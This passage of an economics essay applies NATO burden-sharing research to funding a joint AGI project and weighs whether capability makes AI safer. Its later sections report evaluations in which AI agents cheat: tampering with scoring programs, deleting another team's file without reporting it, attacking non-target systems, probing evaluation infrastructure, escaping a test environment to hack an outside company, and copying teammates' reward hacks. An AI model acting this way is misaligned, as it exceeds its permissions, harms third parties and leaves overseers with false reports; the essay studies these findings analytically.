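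Murdoch and Sandler applied a refined version of the joint-product model to data on 12 allies in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO* (1982). They built on this in *Complementarity, Free Riding, and the Military Expenditures of NATO Allies* (1984), which tested whether allies responded differently to each other's spending when the doctrine changed. If flexible response had made the outputs complements, then when the others spent more, an ally should have cut its own budget less than before, or even raised it.

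Cornes and Sandler report that the results for nine allies strongly supported the prediction. Harrison (2019), in *The Cold War*, a lecture on burden sharing, adds that non-nuclear allies tended to spend more when the nuclear powers did, and that after 1974 the budgets of countries other than the United States became more complementary.

The timing makes this less conclusive than it sounds. Cornes and Sandler date flexible response to 1973, and Harrison to an announcement by the US defence secretary in 1974, but NATO had formally adopted the strategy in 1967. A change in the mid-1970s could also reflect the oil crisis, which strained every ally's budget at once. The study is good evidence that allies' behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that doctrine was the cause.

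Sandler and Murdoch (1990), in *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?*, made a broader comparison with data on ten allies from 1956 to 1987. The joint-product version of their model fitted better than the pure public version for all ten. They also tested whether the allies cooperated. Under Nash-Cournot behaviour, which the ten-state example assumed, each ally takes the others' spending as given. Under Lindahl behaviour, each pays a share of the cost that matches its share of the benefit, which leads to an efficient total. The tests supported Nash-Cournot behaviour for five allies and Lindahl for none. Private benefits raised the allies' contributions but did not make them cooperate.

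The balance between public and private benefits can also shift back. Harrison reproduces estimates by Sandler and the economist Keith Hartley of America's share of NATO's military spending and of the benefits, which they measure by population, GDP and exposed borders. In 1980 America paid 55 percent of the costs and received 31 percent of the benefits. By 1985, after a large rearmament, it paid 72 percent and received 34 percent. Harrison takes this as a partial return to the 1960s pattern. Some of the jump may come from the very strong dollar of 1985, and the measure of benefits leaves out America's interests outside Europe.

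Harrison describes research on seven pairs of allies before 1945, when there was no nuclear deterrent to share. In five pairs, the partners could do little to defend each other's territory, and the smaller, poorer country tended to carry the heavier burden, which is the opposite of what Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO. In the other two, Belgium and Czechoslovakia could rely on France because French pressure on Germany protected them directly. Before 1914, most of the great powers treated their formal allies as rivals. Austria, for example, could not leave its defence to Germany because it needed help in the Balkans, where Germany had little to offer. NATO seems to have been unusual in how much of its defence its members could share.

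### Free riding since the Cold War

Later studies differ on how far complementarity went. *Net spills among NATO allies* describes one group that finds free riding and another that finds growing complementarity since the early 1970s, though the second group still finds some free riding.

*A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) provides the clearest estimate of how much an ally cuts its defence spending when others spend more. It covers 27 allies with data up to 2021 and gives more weight to spending by nearby allies. If all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1 percent, an ally cuts its own by 0.21 to 0.31 percent over the following 15 years. The range reflects different starting dates for the data, the earliest of which is 1975. The first-year cut is much smaller, at 0.016 percent in the longest dataset, because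 budgets change slowly.

These results count against the stronger version of the joint-product story, in which flexible response led allies to spend more when others did, instead of free riding. But they also suggest military spending is far from a pure public good. Consider an ally that accounts for 3 percent of NATO's spending. If the rest spend 1 percent more, the extra money equals about a third of that ally's military budget. In the simplest pure public good model, where income doesn't matter, the ally would cut its own spending by that whole amount, so a cut of 0.3 percent is tiny. Private benefits could explain most of the difference, but so could inertia, or the fact that much American spending does little for Europe.

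Free riding also varies with what the money buys. *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) found the most free riding in equipment spending between 1991 and 2022, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. This fits the joint-product model if governments value military jobs at home, but that explanation is a guess. *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991-2020* adds foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending and still finds that allies spend less when others spend more.

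### Threat, pressure and domestic politics

*Free-riding in alliances* points out that large countries have wider military interests and would therefore spend more even without free riding. It therefore examines how smaller allies' spending grew between 1956 and 1988 in response to growth in American and Soviet spending. Most of the smaller allies did free ride, but the smallest were no worse than the rest. This contradicts Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction about size but supports their more basic claim.

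Low spending may also be part of a bargain. Lanoszka's *Do Allies Really Free Ride* argues that European allies accepted limits on their own forces, above all by not acquiring nuclear weapons, in return for American protection. If so, their small military budgets are partly a concession to the United States. Britain and France did build nuclear weapons, which Harrison attributes to doubts about whether the United States would use its own to defend them.

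Threats and American pressure can also move every ally's budget at the same time. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's main finding held when they added Russian military spending, distance from Russia and the support that host countries give to American forces (a rough proxy for American pressure) to their model. Domestic politics is harder to isolate. Governments struggle to raise taxes or cut military payrolls quickly, which may be why last year's budget predicts this year's so well.

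Recent increases in defence spending have several possible causes. NATO allies set a goal of 2 percent of GDP in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, but only 11 met it in 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 they raised the goal to 3.5 percent by 2035. HCSS's *Defence burden sharing in Europe*, an analysis from a Dutch think tank, links both goals to American pressure. The United States still spent $2,244 per person on defence in 2024, while European members spent an average of $593 per person.

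The joint European increases since 2022 are consistent with both models, so they don't show that defence has become more private. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that in a war or an extreme emergency, a country may spend everything it gains from its allies' efforts on still more defence. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces arrived in large numbers. Van Dam (2025), a master's thesis with data up to 2024, finds that richer European members spend disproportionately more in year-by-year comparisons, but finds no stable long-run relationship between an ally's share of GDP and its defence burden. The 2025 goal is too new to have produced a test.

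The joint-product model therefore holds in a modest form. Private benefits help explain what allies spend, but allies still free ride. The evidence that a change in doctrine can reverse free riding is much weaker.

### From separate arsenals to a shared budget

The NATO evidence suggests that members' contributions to an AGI project would depend on how much of the benefit each could keep, and that the project's rules could change that share. If the leading member promised to defend everyone's computer networks with its own AI, regardless of what they had paid, the others would be in much the same position as European governments under massive retaliation. They would have more reason to contribute if each had to defend its own networks and received model access in proportion to its payments.

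But flexible response gave European governments a reason to buy conventional forces in particular, which mostly protect the country that owns them. Giving an AGI project's funders access in proportion to what they pay could similarly attract money for capability and add little to safety. Total contributions would then be a poor measure of how much the project had helped anyone outside it.

The parallel is also weaker than it looks because NATO allies mostly maintain separate arsenals. Each ally chooses its own mix of weapons, commands them and can withdraw them. Members of a joint AGI project would pay into one budget, so they would have to agree on how to split the cost and what to buy.

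NATO has a small programme that works more like this. Its members share the cost of common infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, according to percentages they negotiate. The shares below are calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960.

| Country | Share of allies' income | Share of military budgets | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.0% | 74.2% | 37.0% |
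| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Allies with higher national incomes tended to spend a smaller percentage of income on infrastructure, the reverse of the usual pattern. The rank correlation across all 14 allies was −0.54. Olson and Zeckhauser attribute this mainly to cost sharing. An ally pays the full price of another tank it buys, but only its percentage of the cost of another pipeline the group builds.

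Private benefits would have had the same effect, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The facilities were in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host country. Infrastructure was also cheap compared with armies, so a small country could gain some prestige by paying for it. Something similar might happen in an AGI project if members competed to host its data centres, but the project would cost much more.

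Olson and Zeckhauser also cite a proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling to fix each state's percentage of the spending and leave the total open. A state with a 10 percent share would know that for every million it agreed to spend, the others would spend nine million. In the ten-state example, this would lead every state to want the efficient level. Real states differ, and the total is efficient only if each state's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit. A state would have a reason to hide how much it values safety if it expected its share to depend on that.

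States also have to pay what they agreed to pay. The United Nations assigns each member a share of its budget, and countries that fell behind risked losing prestige and membership rights. Even so, in 1961 larger economies were more likely than smaller ones to pay their full share or more (rank correlation of 0.40 across 97 members).

An AGI project might be able to enforce payment more easily than a defence alliance can. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that large powers lose their best bargaining tool when they sign an alliance treaty, the threat to leave a small ally undefended. Carrying out that threat would also hurt the large powers if the ally then fell to a common enemy. A project could suspend a member's access to its models with much less harm to itself, at least until that member had its own copy of the weights.

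## Does building capability make AI safer or more dangerous?

American nuclear weapons protected every NATO ally, but they also threatened countries outside the alliance. An AGI project could likewise protect some states and endanger others. The ten-state example left this out by assuming that each unit of the joint activity yields capability and safety but no harm. If capability also endangers outsiders, states that build more of it for their private benefit could leave the public worse off.

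Much depends on whether capability and safety are complements in production, meaning that making one lowers the cost of making the other. They could be complements in consumption without being complements in production. For example, a government might value capability more in a safer world even if building capability made safety harder to achieve.

### How performance affects the cost of safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, present a model of developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. More performance improves its chance of winning, and more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Two equations describe what the compute produces:

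P = B × (performance compute)^n

S = A × (safety compute)^m × P^(−θ)

P is the system's performance. S is the odds that its developer avoids causing a disaster, so S = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and the exponents m and n measure how quickly the results improve with more compute.

The parameter θ (theta) measures how performance affects safety. If θ is positive, a stronger system is less safe for the same safety spending, and its developer faces a "safety tax". If θ is zero, performance does not affect safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety cheaper, so performance and safety are complements in production.

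Suppose performance doubles while safety compute stays the same. At θ = 0.5, S falls by 29 percent, because 2^(−0.5) is about 0.71. A developer that started with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster would now have about a 14 percent chance. At θ = −0.5, S rises by 41 percent, and the chance of disaster falls from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

An AGI project would presumably expand its safety work along with its capability work, which changes the answer. In the table, m and n are both 0.5, as in one of Jensen and colleagues' illustrations, so four times the compute gives twice the result.

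| θ | Change in S if performance doubles and safety compute doesn't change | Safety compute needed to keep S constant if performance doubles | Change in S if both kinds of compute double |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +41% | Half as much | +68% |
| 0 | None | The same | +41% |
| 0.5 | −29% | 2 times as much | +19% |
| 1 | −50% | 4 times as much | None |
| 1.5 | −65% | 8 times as much | −16% |

At θ = 0.5, higher performance makes safety harder to achieve, but doubling the whole programme still raises S by 19 percent because the extra safety work more than offsets the added difficulty. Growth reduces safety only if θ is greater than m/n, which is 1 here. A joint project could therefore become safer as it grew, even if capability made safety harder, provided that it didn't cut safety's share of compute.

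Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when developers choose that share themselves, as real developers do. If the developers are identical, making compute cheaper for all of them reduces the chance of disaster when θ is below m/n and increases it when θ is above m/n. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so it is not a general proof. They also had little evidence for the safety equation. Researchers had found in many experiments that performance follows a power law in compute, but they had done far fewer experiments on safety.

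### Arguments for a negative and a positive θ

Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ, and there are reasonable arguments for either sign.

One argument for a negative θ, from Blomquist and colleagues, is that safety work often needs strong models. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that some researchers may want more advanced reasoning in AI systems to study long-term safety problems. The paper itself describes the effects of capability on safety as mixed and recommends work that improves safety relative to capability.

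Strong models can also help to supervise other models. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for this. In one method, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge, who might not have found them alone. Capable models could also improve monitoring, because they can review far more activity than people can while still using some judgement. If AI begins to speed up its own development, Shah and colleagues expect to need AI to do more of the safety research as well.

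Ordinary commercial pressure may push θ in the same direction. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they performed well and were safe. Greater capability also reduces unintentional errors. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. A better-informed system would avoid the overload.

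But supervision gets harder as the gap between the system and its supervisor grows. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person judging the quality of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. An AI supervisor might understand the move, but it could share the system's faults or even cooperate with it. A weaker, more trusted system may be unable to take over a complicated process from a highly capable agent, or to shut the process down safely.

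Stronger systems may also do more damage when they fail. The parameter θ doesn't capture this, because it affects only the odds of a disaster and the model treats the damage from a disaster as fixed. Suppose θ is −0.5 and doubling performance cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to 7.3 percent. If the stronger system would also do 50 percent more damage, the expected damage rises by about 9 percent, even though safety has become easier to produce.

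The sign probably depends on the design choice as well. Shah and colleagues call for developers to measure "safety-performance tradeoffs" and describe several:

- An agent that asks permission before irreversible actions is easier to control but slower and more annoying to use.
- Training an agent only on the results of short tasks gives it less chance to learn elaborate ways of cheating, but a crude version of this could leave it unable to make long-term plans.
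- Removing texts that predict AI will turn against people might stop a model from learning to behave that way. It might also make the model worse at helping with safety research.

They also point to a design choice that seems to improve both capability and safety. Models that write out their reasoning before answering perform better, and supervisors can check that reasoning. However, the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is doing, and a future model that reasons without words might perform even better. Developers could therefore end up having to trade capability against safety.

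Jensen and colleagues make a related distinction between investing in a better system and using it more ambitiously. Letting a self-driving car leave the motorway and drive through a city makes it more useful but also makes the same level of safety more expensive. An AGI project would do both. It might have a low θ while it trained a better model and a high θ when its members gave that model control of more of their economies.

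### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares 26 chat models on tests of capability and safety to look for a link between the two. The models include Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than today's best.

The researchers collected each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted combination of these results that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, where higher results always meant safer.

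| What the benchmark tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving responses that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
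| Avoiding unethical behaviour in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the top three safety benchmarks were at least as closely related to capability as a typical capability benchmark was. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as safety progress, a practice that Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

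Some safety properties improve when any developer builds a better model, including a developer outside the project. This seems to help the incentive channel, but it also means that an AGI project would add little public safety by supplying the properties at the top of the table. The project would need separate work to improve those at the bottom.

The most negative correlation is close to inevitable, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology unless its developers remove that knowledge. The result for sycophancy is more surprising, because a capable model should find it easier to tell when its user is wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that capability improves scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics more reliably than scores on tests of how it behaves. They also warn against trusting this kind of intuition without testing it.

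Even the choice of formula can determine whether safety appears to improve with capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration, so it improves with capability even if calibration doesn't.

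Ren and colleagues stress that better scores on most safety benchmarks would not mean lower risk overall. A model could become both more truthful and more useful to someone planning an attack, and the second change could raise risk more than the first reduces it.

### Models of similar ability behave differently

Results from 2026 are still mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks and finds that models that follow instructions better generally act more safely, excluding runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, finds much less benefit from greater capability. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's capability measure but slightly worse on its harm measure.

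Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how easily comparing a small number of models can mislead. Scores on two safety tests appeared to trade off across seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

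In fictional scenarios that tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models behaved worse, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. This correlation seems too weak to support a general claim that knowledge makes models behave badly.

Two models with similar knowledge can behave very differently. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both answered about 33 percent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On AgentHarm, where a score of 1 means the agent completed none of the harmful tasks, Claude scored 0.81 and Mixtral 0.24. But a high score isn't always evidence of safe behavior. The best score, 0.89, came from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the comparison, which may have been too weak to complete the tasks.

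Training could explain many of these differences. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated. Fine-tuning aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than one would expect from general improvements in capability.

Recent tests of cheating show the largest gaps. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

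| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The first three are recent models from leading laboratories, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in cheating. The test has only 25 scenarios, so small gaps may be noise. Faisal reports a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose central estimate is also 4.1 percent. But the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to dismiss as noise.

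A model that rarely cheats can still be unsafe in other ways. On another Gray Swan test, which hides hostile instructions in material an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, a possible conflict of interest.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion about capability in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five OpenAI and Anthropic models that had to hack into simulated systems to find hidden strings of characters. All five sometimes broke the rules, for instance by attacking a system that wasn't the target. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. AISI found no clear trend between capability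 and cheating, and concluded that training methods substantially affect cheating.

AISI also explains that a constant rate of cheating would not be reassuring, because stronger models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one case, a setup error by AISI made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but a more capable model might have got in.

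These rates depend heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. They cheated in 33.0 percent of runs without a warning and in 8.5 percent under the strictest warning, so a few sentences of instructions, which cost almost nothing, cut the average rate by a factor of about four. However, four models cheated more when warned, and many attempts shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure.

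Most of these tests also examine one agent at a time, while an AGI project would probably run thousands together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so when the system had accepted the teammate's cheat. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so catching a cheat often failed to stop it from spreading. A low cheating rate for a single agent could therefore be a poor guide to how a large group would behave.

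The comparisons are good evidence that developers have a choice about how their models behave. They fit the earlier suggestion that an AGI project could vary its mix of outputs widely. The project's rules therefore matter, since members could get strong models that behave either well or badly.

However, these tests can't be used to estimate θ. It describes what happens when performance changes and safety spending stays the same, and the tests don't record what each developer spent on safety. OpenAI's low cheating rate could mean either that stronger models are cheaper to make safe or that OpenAI spent heavily on safety. A better experiment would apply the same safety training, at the same cost, to models of different strengths, and measure how often they failed and how much damage they did.

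### Danger as a third output

We can add the harm from capability to the ten-state example as a third output, danger. Each unit of the joint activity still yields capability worth 9 to the state that builds it and safety worth 1 to every state. Each unit now also creates danger that harms every state, including the builder, by an amount d.

Suppose d is 3. Each state counts only its own capability, share of the safety and share of the danger, so it chooses 9 + 1 − 3 = 7 units. For the group, each additional unit is worth 9 + 10 − 30 = −11 even before subtracting its cost, so the efficient amount is zero.

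Together, the ten states build 70 units. Each state gets capability worth 63 and spends 24.5 building it, but the harm from the danger exceeds the benefit from the safety by 140. This leaves each state 101.5 worse off than if nobody had built anything. Even so, no state gains by stopping alone, because it would give up its own capability and still face the danger from the other nine.

The next table shows other values of d. Its last column covers a country outside the group, assuming it values safety and danger as members do but gets no capability.

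| Danger per unit (d) | Level each state chooses | Efficient level | Net benefit to each member | Effect on an outside country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19 | 140 | +100 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 14 | 87.9 | +47.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 40.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | −40 | −80 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | −101.5 | −140 |

The states build too little of the bundle when d is below 1, because it helps outsiders, and too much when d is above 1, because it harms them. When d is exactly 1, the safety and the danger cancel out, so each state's selfish choice is also efficient.

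The value of capability affects how much outsiders gain or lose, but not whether they gain or lose. If capability were worth 20 instead of 9 and d were still 3, each state would build 18 units and an outside country would lose 360 instead of 140. The incentive channel would then make things worse, because the private benefit that led states to produce more safety in the original example would lead them to produce even more danger.

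The budget channel might not be able to repair this. At d = 3, the project would need 140 units of safety-only work to prevent any net harm to outsiders, which would cost 700 at the earlier price of 5 per unit. But each state's capability is worth only 38.5 more than it cost to build, so even if the project collected that entire surplus from all ten states, it would have 385, enough for 77 units. Safety-only work would have to cost less than about 2.75 per unit for 385 to pay for all 140 units.

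The value of d is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Capability work has already caused small harms to outsiders. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

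Danger per unit probably also varies a lot with what a project builds. A model that predicts how proteins fold and an agent that can attack computer networks might cost the same to train but pose very different risks. A project could therefore reduce d by choosing which capabilities to develop first.

### Would others create the danger anyway?

A supporter of an AGI project could accept this argument but reply that only the danger the project adds should count. Companies are already building frontier AI. If the project used chips and researchers that those companies would otherwise have used, some of its danger would replace theirs. Shah and colleagues make the related point that restraint may achieve little if an incautious developer races ahead.

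To test the reply, let r be the share of the project's work that replaces equally dangerous work elsewhere. At d = 3, each unit then adds danger of only 3 × (1 − r). Suppose first that the outside work would have produced no public safety. Each unit of the project's work then still adds 1 unit of safety, so outsiders gain if r is more than two-thirds.

But outside developers do safety work too, and the project would replace some of it. If their work yields half as much safety per unit as the project's, r must be more than 0.8 for outsiders to gain. If it yields just as much, outsiders end up worse off under partial replacement and no better off under full replacement. The reply therefore works only if most of what the project builds replaces what other developers would have built, and the project is clearly safer than those developers.

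How much safer the project needs to be depends on who can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues consider one case in which every developer can cause a disaster, so the risks add up as more developers take part, and another in which only the winner of the race can. The table applies both cases to two outside developers, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a project with a 5 percent chance, assuming all three are equally likely to win.

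| Who is developing AI | Chance of disaster if any developer can cause one | Chance of disaster if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| Two outside developers | 19% | 10% |
| Two outside developers and the project | 23% | 8.3% |
| One outside developer and the project | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| The project alone | 5% | 5% |

If any developer can cause a disaster, a project that joins the race without replacing anyone makes the world more dangerous, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals. If only the winner can cause one, joining helps because the project might win instead of someone more careless. The first assumption seems more accurate for misuse, since an attacker can pick the developer with the weakest safeguards. It also fits the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test rather than after anyone had won a race. The second assumption fits a disaster that only the most advanced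 system could cause.

The table holds each outside developer's risk constant, but competition could change it. In the second row, the benefit under the winner-only rule disappears if the project's arrival leads both rivals to cut corners, raising their risk from 10 to 12.5 percent. In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals can often make disaster more likely, partly because the rivals then neglect safety to keep up.

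A very large subsidy has the opposite effect in Jensen and colleagues' model. If one developer gets compute so cheaply that nobody else can compete, it no longer needs to worry about the race and can spend heavily on safety. This is the best argument for a dominant AGI project, but it assumes a prize of fixed size. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold if developers also value performance for its own sake. Members of an AGI project would value performance, since they would be paying for better medicine, stronger armies or faster growth, so they might use a large lead to build still more capability.

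It is hard to estimate r in advance. While chips are scarce, a project that bought many of them would leave fewer for companies, and r could be high. Over several years, though, its public money would encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and total AI development would grow. So a project that only competed with existing companies would probably replace less outside work over time. It would replace much more if it absorbed those companies, or if its members banned frontier training outside it.

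## What happens if states can get capability without paying for safety?

As long as companies outside an AGI project build frontier AI, they will want to sell it. A government could then buy capability without joining the project, and it could pay for safety research separately if it wanted any. Cornes and Sandler's basic model leaves out both options, because in that model the two outputs are only available together.

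### Three ways to buy coffee and forest

Kotchen extended the model to let people buy the private good or contribute to the public good separately. For example, shade-grown coffee protects forest because it grows under the trees instead of on cleared land, but a coffee drinker can also buy ordinary coffee or donate to a conservation charity.

Suppose a bag of ordinary coffee costs 10, and a donation of 10 protects one plot of forest. A bag of shade-grown coffee costs 12 and protects half a plot. Buying the same coffee and forest protection separately would cost 15. If shade-grown coffee cost more than 15, nobody in the model would buy it, and if it cost 10 or less, nobody would buy ordinary coffee. Between those prices, nobody would both buy ordinary coffee and donate, because buying some shade-grown coffee instead would achieve the same result for less.

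A person who buys shade-grown coffee may therefore also buy ordinary coffee or donate, but not both. The effect on the forest differs in each case.

The bundle makes protecting forest cheaper for someone who also buys ordinary coffee, so this person protects more forest than before. A shade-grown bag costs 2 more than an ordinary one and protects half a plot, so protecting a whole plot costs 4 instead of the 10 it would cost through a charity.

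For someone who also donates, another plot still costs 10, but coffee is now cheaper. A shade-grown bag costs 12 and saves the buyer a donation of 5, so the coffee in it effectively costs 7. If cheaper coffee doesn't change how much forest the buyer wants, the bundle just replaces donations and the total amount of forest stays the same. If coffee and forest are substitutes, so that cheaper coffee makes the buyer want less forest, the total falls.

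For example, a coffee drinker with 160 to spend might at first buy 8 bags of ordinary coffee and donate enough to protect 8 plots of forest. When shade-grown coffee becomes available, the drinker buys 13 bags of it for 156, which protects 6.5 plots, and donates the remaining 4, which protects another 0.4. The drinker now buys only shade-grown coffee but protects 6.9 plots in total, 1.1 fewer than before.

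Brumme (2022), in *How Does a "Green" Good Affect Environmental Quality and Social Welfare?*, solves a version with two consumers, whose tastes make coffee and forest neither complements nor substitutes. Suppose each dollar spent on the bundle yields 0.8 units of the private good and 0.4 of the public good. Introducing the bundle then doubles the total public good if both consumers also buy the ordinary product, and leaves it unchanged if both also donate. In both cases, the total is the same fraction of the efficient amount as it was without the bundle.

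Brumme finds that this shortfall disappears if both consumers buy only the bundle. This is partly because the model defines efficiency for these consumers in a way that also excludes donations and the ordinary product.

### When the bundle does no harm

*Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen, 2006) shows that, under reasonable conditions, markets for goods that bundle private and public benefits can improve or damage both the environment and social welfare. Welfare can fall even though each buyer chooses the bundle freely, because a buyer who then donates less to the public good ignores what other people lose.

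The total can't fall if nobody was donating beforehand, since there are no donations to replace. It also doesn't fall if the private and public goods are complements, meaning here that cheaper coffee makes people want more forest. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) describes another of Kotchen's results, that bundles with no cost advantage over their parts leave the total at the level voluntary donations would have reached. This happens, for example, when a company simply donates a share of its revenue to charity.

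The result for complements may not hold when buyers can choose between several bundles. Chan and Kotchen consider a buyer who splits spending between one bundle that is better at providing the private good and another that is better at providing the public good. If the first bundle gets better at providing the private good, that good becomes cheaper. But shifting money to the second bundle now means giving up more of the private good, which in effect makes the public good more expensive. The total amount of the public good can therefore fall, even if the buyer sees the two goods as complements.

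A government that belonged to a safety-heavy AGI project could get capability without paying for safety by also buying models from a company that did little safety work. If the company's models improved, the government might spend more on them and less on the project.

Snibbe (2007) reports in *A Tarnish on Green Goods* that Kotchen was still optimistic about green products on balance, but wanted consumers to consider how buying them affected their charitable giving.

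### How the outside price limits the charge for safety

In the AGI version of this example, ordinary coffee is a model from an outside company, and a donation is money for a national safety institute.

Suppose outside companies sell capability for 1 per unit. The project sells equally good capability, but each unit comes with half a unit of safety. Each of ten states values a unit of safety at 0.1. A state will pay at most 1.05 for the bundle, because the safety in it is worth only 0.05 to that state. All ten states would benefit from the safety, so the bundle would be worth up to 1.50 to them together, including 0.50 for the safety. The outside price therefore limits the charge for safety to a tenth of what the safety is worth to all ten states.

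If capability costs the project 1 to produce and the half unit of safety bundled with it costs 0.15, the project must charge at least 1.15 per bundle to break even. Every state would then buy capability elsewhere, even though each bundle would have given the group a net gain of 0.35.

How much the states want capability makes no difference. If a unit of capability is worth 3 to a state, the state gains 2 by buying it outside for 1, so it will still pay no more than 1.05 for the bundle. In the earlier ten-state example, states produced much more safety when they valued capability highly, but they had no other source of it. When they have another source, only the project's advantage over that source can help pay for safety.

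The next table keeps the value of 3 and varies the outside option. If a model stays useful for 24 months, as assumed here, each month of delay reduces that value by 0.125.

| Capability available outside the project | Most a state would pay for the bundle | Left for safety after capability costs |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, available now | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 percent less valuable, available now | 1.35 | 0.35 |
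| Equally good, four months later | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| Equally good, eight months later | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| None | 3.05 | 2.05 |

A four-month lead would cover the 0.15 that safety costs in this example. But the table assumes the outside price stays at 1. If a state could download a model for free and run it for 0.5, a four-month lead would raise the limit only to 1.05.

Governments could raise the limit by making outside capability more expensive. A tax of 0.3 per unit would raise it from 1.05 to 1.35 in the top row, and an enforced ban on outside development would put the states in the bottom row. Kotchen's model gives a reason for some caution about taxes. In it, raising the price of ordinary coffee leads people to protect more forest if coffee and forest are substitutes. If they are complements, people could protect more or less, because those who cut back on coffee would also want less forest.

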